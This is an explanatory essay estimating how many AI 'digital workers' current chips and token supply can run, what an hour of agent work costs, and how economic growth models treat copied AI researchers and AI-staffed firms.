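Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, has opposing effects on the number of workers. It adds computing that the 6ND rule leaves out. If this doubled the total computing and training still took 100 days, the developer would need twice as many chips and could later run twice as many copies on them. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length, so each task uses more tokens, which lowers the number of workers.

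### From OpenAI's chips to 7 million workers

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's number of tokens in two ways, using the company's actual hardware and usage. The first started with the chips. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures any chip's computing power against that of Nvidia's H100. About 44% of this, or 480,000, was running models and could do roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably has 50 billion to 300 billion active weights, which means 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. The chips could therefore produce about 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

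The other method started from customer use. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and, at its recent rate of growth, would have reached about 4 billion by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion.

The 4,000-token figure is a weak point in the estimate from customers. In its 2026 article, Epoch AI cites records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average reply is only about 800 tokens. Replies of that length would lower the estimate to 4 trillion tokens a day. But OpenRouter's traffic may not resemble ChatGPT's, and the estimate from chips doesn't depend on message length.

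Epoch AI combined both estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It checked this against Google, whose models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The two companies seem similar in size, but Google's total very likely includes the text its models read as well as what they wrote.

If a digital worker uses 240,000 tokens per working day, 19 trillion tokens are enough for about 80 million workers. The METR figures give 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's median of 7 million is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, and is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Existing customers were already using these tokens, so OpenAI could not have used them for new work without dropping those customers.

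Some earlier studies compared chips with the human brain instead. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is about 60 times 116,000.

The brain-based count is so low because it assumes that a digital worker needs as much computing as a brain, for which it uses a very uncertain figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second, so a brain would use more than 10¹⁴ operations per token, hundreds of times as many as GPT-5. For a task that GPT-5 can already do, the number of tokens it uses is a better measure of the computing needed. The brain might be a better guide to a future AI that can do everything a person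 can, since nobody knows how large such a model would have to be.

### Other counts, before and since

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His estimate is much larger than the ones above because he expected human-level AI to need a far larger training run than anyone had yet attempted. For scale, *Counting AGIs* notes that a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

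Dean's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It covers only the 6% of a leading company's computing that Dean expects to go to running AI researchers. Even so, Dean's table has 300,000 copies in early 2027, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. (The forecast's summary rounds the second figure up to a million.)

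Each copy in Dean's forecast does much more work than one human worker. It runs at 430 tokens a second, about 50 times as fast as a person thinks, and never stops, so it does about 150 days of human work every day. By that measure, 600,000 copies equal more than 90 million workers. With the METR figures, they equal 3 million to 28 million.

The number of copies also depends partly on how fast the company wants each one to run. Dean calculates how 1,000 specialised chips of a kind expected in 2027 could run a model with 10 trillion weights. Running as many copies as the memory allows gives 440,000, each writing 45 tokens a second. Spreading each running model over ten chips and giving it only a few tasks at once gives 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only about a fifteenth as much work in total. A company might still choose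 speed for research in which every step depends on the one before.

OpenAI has many more chips than it had when Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. With every other assumption unchanged, the estimate rises from 7 million to about 11 million. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, the same method would give about 43 million by the end of the year. This probably overstates the gain, because newer models tend to reason for longer.

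Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. They used the supply of fast memory, which limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once with the best models of October 2026. Since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, Li and Bye equate the agents to 140 million to 700 million employees.

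With DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Choosing a model that takes less compute to run alone raises the count more than tenfold. Li and Bye compare only hours and note that the quality of the agents' work varies.

Companies' use of agents is still far below these totals. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. At that rate, 10,000 researchers, Epoch AI's rough figure for the combined staff of all the leading developers in 2025, would use 31,000 agent-workdays a day. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

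### Longer reasoning means fewer copies

A developer can make a model more capable by spending more on training or by letting it reason for longer over each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if most of the improvement came from longer reasoning. The expense would then move from F to m in the average-cost formula.

Studies that Ord cites suggest that using ten times as much computing for each task often improves the results about as much as using three to ten times as much in training. But the developer pays for training only once, and for the extra reasoning on every task.

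Dario Amodei estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies. Ord points out that if each task then takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The 375,000 workers in the middle row of the first table would become 3,750. (One could also keep all the copies and let each work 100 times more slowly.)

Longer reasoning would also make each worker more expensive to run. Ord argues that the first AI able to do a whole job as well as a person might initially cost more than a human employee. A model that costs $2 an hour to run would cost $200 an hour if it had to reason 100 times as long. Many people instead expect such an AI to cost much less than a person, so that its owner can run many copies at once and spend the profits on more chips. If Ord is right, safety researchers and governments could study the AI before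 it became cheap enough to change the economy.

This period might be short, because a developer can distil the results of long reasoning into a new model that produces them directly. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It played 25,000 games in which it searched many moves ahead, learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process using its improved predictions. This moves computation back into training and reduces the amount needed for each later game. The steep fall in the price of GPT-4-level work also suggests that expensive abilities soon become cheaper.

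Longer reasoning helps most in mathematics and programming, where a model can check its answers, and least with tasks that people do by intuition. Early copies might therefore be few and expensive to run when the work is a hard proof, but plentiful when it is routine letters.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. It calculated the GPT-5 figure by multiplying the task's 100,000 to 1 million tokens by OpenAI's price of $10 per million. The figure is for a typical task that GPT-5 can do.

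The comparison is much less favourable for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated the cost per hour of human work replaced, using a METR chart that shows how the length of the tasks each model can complete increases with spending on tokens.

| Worker | Cost per hour on shorter tasks | Cost per hour near the model's limit |
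|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (from xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

People cost about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. A model's cost rises faster than that once it nears its limit, because each further gain takes more tokens than the last.

The figures near the limit also leave out the cost of failed attempts. METR defines a model's limit as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. At $350 an hour, each o3 attempt at a 90-minute task costs $525. If failures do no harm and each new attempt has the same chance of success, o3 needs two attempts on average, which brings the cost to $1,050 for a task that a person would finish for $180.

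Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that these estimates may be several times too high. Ord still sees moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as models take on longer tasks, so a model may be able to do a job some time before it is cheap enough to be worth using. But other work with METR's data suggests that the cost of AI relative to human pay has not risen from one leading model to the next.

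Bills from 2026 provide more evidence, though most reflect the hours an agent runs rather than the work it finishes. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for $1.3 million a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if each ran around the clock. With more economical settings, the cost would have been about $3,000 per agent, or $4 an hour. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one attempt at one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, its test of long programming projects, took an AI 19 days and cost $2,600, or less than $6 an hour.

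An agent at $6 an hour may do an engineer's week of work in a day or spend 19 days on something that doesn't work, so the hourly price alone doesn't show whether it is worth paying for. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worth the money. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By comparison, Ord's engineer, at $120 an hour, costs $960 a day. OpenAI spends less on these agents than an outside company would, because it pays only the cost of running its own models.

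### Demand has been growing faster than the supply of tokens

For its May 2026 article, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of Moonshot AI's K3. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then corrected the result with measurements from 111 test runs.

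The last column below converts its results into digital workers, using the 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day that GPT-5 would need on METR's tasks. Kimi K2.6 might need more or fewer.

| Tokens the model reads for every 1,000 it writes | Tokens written per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65 million to 650 million |
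| 128,000 | 500 million | 5 million to 54 million |

The same chips can support 40 times as many workers on short requests as on long ones. Doing an employee's job typically involves long requests, such as revising a large program, while ordinary chatbot questions are more like the short ones. An estimate based on chatbot traffic will therefore tend to exaggerate the number of workers.

Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year. The total computing power of chips was growing at that rate, and their memory speed slightly faster, at 4.1 times a year. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens Google processed and on an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View.

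Epoch AI estimated how large demand could become by looking at heavy users. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could supply 6 billion tokens a second with requests of 25,000 tokens. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the high estimate of demand would overtake supply in about five months and the low estimate in about three years. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the high estimate already exceeded supply.

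Epoch AI calls these measures of demand imperfect. A token from a tiny model that summarises search results counts the same as one from the best model, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of tokens each kind of model produces. Much of the tenfold growth may have come from small models that need few chips.

Supply has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. That November, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The figure comes from a new index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* because arithmetic alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. If demand grew tenfold a year, supply growing at this rate would still fall further behind.

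Li and Bye think there could be too many agents instead. If companies used a fifth of the computing that Li and Bye forecast to serve paying customers at October 2026 prices, they would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue had been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless customers' spending grows much faster, prices will have to fall or some of the chips will sit idle.

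The forecasts differ mainly because one counts tokens and the other counts money. If spending grows fivefold while the number of tokens grows tenfold, the average token costs half as much, which fits a shift towards smaller models. Fivefold growth in spending is also only slightly faster than 4.6-fold growth in capacity, so the shortage may be less severe than the token counts suggest. But chip rents and Anthropic's third-quarter costs show that there was a shortage in late 2026. Spending inside OpenAI also pointed to more demand. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, a pace that cannot last because it would multiply spending by about 4,000 in a year.

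### What "millions of workers" means when chips are scarce

A shortage of chips raises the price of a digital worker above the cost of running one. Suppose the available chips can run 10 million digital workers at a cost of $2 an hour each. Customers would pay up to $40 an hour each for 6 million workers to do valuable work, and up to $5 for another 20 million to do routine work. If chips were plentiful, competition would push the price towards $2 and all 26 million would run. With only 10 million available, the price rises to $5, and customers get all the valuable work done but only a fifth of the routine work.

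Now suppose models improve and the valuable work grows to 12 million workers' worth. The price of a digital worker rises to $40 an hour, eight times what it was, and the routine work goes back to people or doesn't get done. Each digital worker still costs $2 an hour to run, so the other $38 goes to whoever controls the chips. Human pay sets a rough ceiling on the price, since few customers would pay more for a copy than for a person who does the job equally well.

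Epoch AI expects a similar division, with companies reserving the largest models for work such as programming while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Millions of people could then have an AI assistant even if only a few companies could afford many copies of the best model.

A single developer has some room to grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that others still use most AI computing power, so OpenAI and Anthropic can expand by taking a larger share. As that share grows, their growth will depend more on how many new chips the world produces.

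Until then, a developer that wants a million copies for its own research has to take chips from its customers, other research or rival bidders. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research with Astra, then its newest model, because early evidence suggested the model had dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. OpenAI's researchers assigned other models additional chips equal to about 85% of that reduction, so little of the computing capacity went unused.

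## What copying does to economic growth: an economy that makes its own chips

If copies of a model could design and build chips, the chip shortage would ease, because each new chip could run another copy to help make more chips. Economists disagree about how this loop would affect growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much the copies will improve and how much essential work only people will be able to do.

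### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

In 1990 Americans produced ten times as much per hour of work as they had a century earlier, largely from the same raw materials but with better knowledge of how to use them. In Romer's example, iron oxide was once useful only as a pigment but had since become the coating on videotape. Because knowledge is nonrival, people, capital and ideas together give increasing returns, so doubling all three more than doubles output, as in Romer's disk-drive example.

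In Romer's model, ideas come from researchers, who also learn from earlier ideas. A patent stops a rival from selling an invention, but it doesn't stop the rival from studying it. With A for the stock of ideas, H for the amount of skilled labour in research and δ for a constant, Romer's equation is

new ideas per year = δ × H × A

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × H. A constant number of researchers therefore keeps ideas growing at the same rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate.

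Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". In 1995 the economist Charles Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen several times over since the 1950s without speeding up growth. The explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so Jones changed the equation. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with R for research effort, it becomes

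new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 – β)

If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of ideas is now δ × R^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises unless research effort rises too.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and β at 3, based on an earlier study of research productivity. At those values, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers. Research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%. If research effort stops growing, growth slowly fades.

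That makes population a limit on growth. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than 20 years, and the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. But the number of copied researchers would depend on chips and software, which research itself improves. With a β of 3, growth would speed up if each doubling of ideas made it possible to run more than eight times as many researchers.

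Around 2000, the economist Robin Hanson built an early model of machine labour in which machines first do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, then take over others as hardware gets cheaper. Growth eventually becomes at least ten times as fast. Trammell and Korinek, who review later models, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, including making more machines. Machines that did all the research would speed up this change but might not bring it about alone, so in these models copied factory workers are a more dependable source of fast growth than copied researchers.

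### Why doubling the chips could more than double output

Human economies get increasing returns from new ideas. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, showed that AI has another source of increasing returns, because a developer can train a model once and copy it. If T is the computing capacity (compute) used for training and I is the compute used to run the copies, output is f(T, I).

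Their argument starts by assuming that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. Output is then proportional to I:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is what a model with training T produces from each unit of running compute.

They also assume that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Longer reasoning, or choosing the best of several attempts, can make up for less training, and distillation does the reverse. Suppose that cutting the training compute by a factor of x takes x^c times as much running compute to get the same output:

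f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so let x equal T. The training compute becomes 1 and the running compute becomes I × T^c. By the first assumption, the output is g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is just a number, **output is proportional to I × T^c.**

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. The studies Ord cites imply a value between about 1 and 2. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each unit of running compute produces twice as much.

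In practice, the trade-off between training compute and running compute works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. No amount of extra reasoning will turn a tiny model into a leading one. Epoch AI shows that there are still increasing returns despite this limit, as long as the trade-off works whenever the ratio of training to running compute is within fixed bounds.

To see why, suppose that c is 1 and that the trade-off works only when training compute is between 1 and 100 times running compute. A developer starts with 10 units of each. Cutting running compute to 0.1 units reduces output to a hundredth. The developer can then cut training compute from 10 units to 1 and raise running compute from 0.1 to 1 without changing output. That leaves a tenth of each kind of compute and a hundredth of the output, so ten times as much of both gives a hundred times the output. The same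 steps work for going from 100 units of each to 10.

The increasing returns must end eventually. If they didn't, a large enough training run would produce a model that needed less than one operation to write a token, which is impossible. GPT-5 probably uses more than 100 billion operations per token, so that limit is very far away. But for any particular kind of work, Epoch AI expects extra training to stop helping at some point. The argument also leaves out the effect of higher output on prices. A company that quadrupled its output of translations would probably have to sell them for less.

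### An economy of chips

Epoch AI then considers an economy in which copies make all the chips. Chips are the only capital, and K is the number of them. A fixed share q of the chips trains models and the rest runs copies. With the constant in the output formula set to 1, the economy follows two equations:

dK/dt = (1 – q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first gives the rate at which copies make new chips. The second gives the rate at which training compute accumulates.

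Epoch AI plots an example in which c is 1, half of the chips go to training, and K and T both start at 1. The equations become

dK/dt = K × T/2

dT/dt = K/2

Dividing the first by the second leaves dK/dT = T, so K equals T²/2 plus a constant. Since K is 1 when T is 1, the constant must be ½:

K = (T² + 1)/2

Substituting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4. The solution that starts at T = 1 is

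T = tan(t/4 + π/4)

The tangent of an angle grows without limit as the angle approaches π/2, which happens here as t approaches π. The number of chips in this economy therefore becomes infinite after about 3.14 units of time.

| Time (t) | Training so far (T) | Chips (K) | Chips if training made no difference (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
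| 3 | 28 | 399 | 4.5 |
| 3.1 | 96 | 4,625 | 4.7 |
| 3.14 | 2,512 | 3.2 million | 4.8 |

In the last column, copies make more chips but never get better at making them, so the economy grows exponentially at a constant 50% per unit of time. When training helps, the growth rate is T/2, which rises as training accumulates. The two economies look almost the same at first.

A unit of time here could be longer or shorter than a year. If the whole process ran a tenth as fast, so that the stock of chips initially grew by 5% a year, the economy would become infinite after 31 years.

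No real economy could do this, because an infinite number of chips would take infinite matter and energy. The equations include no land, raw materials or electricity. In them, all output becomes chips, so nobody consumes anything. Factories take no time to build, chips never wear out, and no step needs a person. The formula for the gains from training also holds however much training has already been done.

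Chips lose about 30% of their value a year through wear and obsolescence, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's larger model of an AI economy. If a unit of time is a year and 30% of the chips drop out annually, the example still reaches infinity, but after 3.8 years instead of 3.1.

A limit on the gains from training has a much greater effect. Suppose that extra training stops helping once T reaches 10, which happens at t = 2.7. From then on the growth rate is constant and the number of chips is finite at every date, though it still multiplies by almost 150 in each unit of time. The number of chips can become infinite only if the gains from training never end, but growth can be extremely fast as long as those gains are large and copies can do all the work.

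### Digital workers in the GATE model

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) includes many of the limits the simple example leaves out. Building a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years, so adding chips quickly makes them more expensive. GATE also caps computing, because too much of it would overheat the planet. The cap is roughly what the most efficient possible chips could do with 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives.

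As in the average-cost formula, training is a fixed cost and running the copies is a variable one. The number of digital workers on a task is

N = C/R

The number of digital workers is C/R, where C is the compute used to run the model on the task and R is the compute one worker needs. Doubling C doubles the number of workers without any more training.

Training determines which tasks the copies can do. GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest, and a larger training run lets the copies do harder ones. Copies can also do slightly harder tasks than their training alone allows by reasoning for longer. If a task calls for ten times as much training as the model has had, each digital worker needs 10 to 100 times as much running compute. Copies cannot do still harder tasks, however many chips are available.

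An imaginary planner decides how to use everything the economy produces. Spending on chips and research leaves less for people to consume now but lets them consume more later. The planner also divides the chips between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running more AI workers on the tasks it can already do.

In simulations with the GATE model, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%, while AI is taking over the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). It passes 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do about 50% to 70% of tasks.

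Potlogea and Ho also tested the model with three assumptions meant to slow growth. Developers captured only a small part of the benefit of their research, so they did less of it. Investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. People who lost their work to AI couldn't move to other tasks. Even with all three assumptions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, which matches the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around the time AI could do all tasks.

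The simulations do not predict dates well. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real plans, was for $500 billion.

Such a huge investment could make sense if AI were about to take over work for which people earn $50 trillion a year. Real investors may be too cautious, or they may know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. One such obstacle is the need for robots. In GATE, software is a perfect substitute for a person at every task, including physical ones, so the factory work in the chip economy is far too easy to automate.

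GATE also leaves out research that improves technology outside AI, which would make growth faster. In the model, copies never discover better medicines or materials. Epoch AI excluded this research because, with many plausible settings, it would have made growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation can't handle.

### The tasks that machines can't do

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that output depends on the tasks AI can't do, even if it does all the others perfectly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces the argument to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They showed that AI could in principle make growth explode by replacing people in research, but that the work hardest to improve would hold growth back.

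Suppose a construction job takes 900 hours of design and paperwork and 100 hours of electrical work, and AI can do only the design and paperwork. If copies of the AI do that work instantly and the firm's designers all retrain as electricians, the firm can finish ten times as many jobs. Adding another million copies wouldn't let it finish more, because each job still needs 100 hours of an electrician's time.

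Most work is a little more flexible than this. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as in the construction example. Between zero and one, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, but every task remains essential.

Jones and Tonetti call these essential tasks weak links. They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

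(1/(1 – s))^(σ/(1 – σ))

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. GATE's default is equivalent to 0.606, but it applies only to tasks done by labour, so the comparison is rough.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Gain in output if σ = 0.3 | Gain in output if σ = 0.606 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 0.9% | 3% |
| Work that people could do remotely at a computer, a third of the economy | 19% | 87% |
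| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times the output | 100 times the output |

The difference between the two columns explains much of the disagreement. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumption, unlimited free work at every computer-based job would give a one-time increase in output of 19%. Under GATE's setting, it would nearly double output.

The 19% excludes any useful work the replaced workers do next. If all the labour and equipment freed by AI could do the remaining work equally well, output would rise by 78%. That is an upper limit, because most accountants can't become good electricians at short notice.

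Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of American productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

The historical figures depend on knowing when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

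Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at their past pace. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth in either future eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

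Population growth still matters in the slower future. If people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, economic growth approaches 19% a year in the very long run, but only because Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1% a year. With a constant population, the same equation gives a long-run growth rate of zero.

Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who disputed some of his figures and arrived at 0.7. The research organisation RAND estimated that growth would be 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average if AI could replace people completely than if it only assisted them, assuming that the AI was safe.

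Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that Jones and Tonetti underestimate how soon automation will happen. It reports that growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, which is higher than in the March version of their paper. The post itself predicts at least 30%.

### When the copies do research

Weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, slow growth only until machines can do them too. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last of these tasks is automated, so the dispute is largely about how long that will take.

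Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that explosive growth could happen soon. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

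Tadepalli asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or human researchers. In most earlier economic models, the answer depends on a single total for research effort, so enough copies of a weak AI model can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

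Tadepalli therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. If AI can do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research then becomes at most six times as fast, even with unlimited copies. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

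The number of copies also limits how fast research can go. If there are only as many digital researchers as human ones, research can at most double in speed, even if the copies can do every task. Spreading the same number of copies over more tasks leaves fewer for each.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both limits rise fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how many times each limit doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A result above 1 means that each round of progress makes possible more than enough research to produce the next.

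| Limit on research speed | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can do (capability) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Work done per unit of compute (efficiency) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above. In simulations that drew values from the full ranges, progress kept accelerating 49% of the time. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so a shortage of digital researchers is a more likely obstacle than a lack of ability.

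Tadepalli's 49% reflects near-total uncertainty about the outcome. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Lasting acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much less computing each new model needs for the same research task.

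Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs digital researchers, but they also need compute for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, along with running compute, training compute and good data. Copies might propose a thousand improvements in an afternoon, but if each test uses 100 chips for a week and the company has 1,000 chips for experiments, it can test only ten a week.

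Each researcher may also contribute less as the number of researchers grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. In Jones's equation, λ represents this limit. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster. Copies with the same weights might duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to have similar ideas. Epoch AI still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, though perhaps later.

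The loop through software could start before the loop through chips, because it needs no new factories or robots. It would also be easier to interrupt, since a shortage of compute for experiments could stall it. Copies that could build factories would get around that shortage, but they would first have to do a lot of physical work that AI still does badly.

Weak links delay the benefits of AI more than they delay its dangers. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines can do the vast majority of essential tasks, whereas breaking a single link can damage the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering but poor at most other work might add little to growth, yet could still help someone hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

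## Firms staffed by copies: a proposal and the first examples

In the growth models, copies of an AI model produce output, and it doesn't matter which firm they work for. In practice, somebody has to decide what each copy does, check its work and take responsibility for its mistakes, as firms do for human workers. Cheap copies could change how large a firm can grow and how few people it needs.

### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

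In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. Buying work adds costs, because the buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract and enforce it. A bakery would waste hours if it hired a new baker every morning, so it employs one for years and tells the baker what to make. On Coase's theory, a firm grows as long as organizing one more task in-house costs less than buying it from someone else.

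Directing work gets more expensive as a firm grows. The firm has to find, train and supervise more people, and the person at the top knows less about what each of them does. In 1967 another economist, Oliver Williamson, modelled this as a loss at every level of management. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, 81% of the original intention survives two levels and 59% survives five. Employees also have aims of their own, such as an easier job or a bigger department, which leads to what economists call the principal-agent problem.

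Copying removes some of these costs and leaves others:

| Cost | One more employee | One more copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding someone able to do the job | Paid for each person | Close to zero once a model can do it |
| Teaching the firm's methods | Paid for each person | Paid once for all copies |
| Doing the work | Wages | Running cost |
| Explaining a particular task | Remains | Remains |
| Checking the work and paying for mistakes | Remains | Remains |

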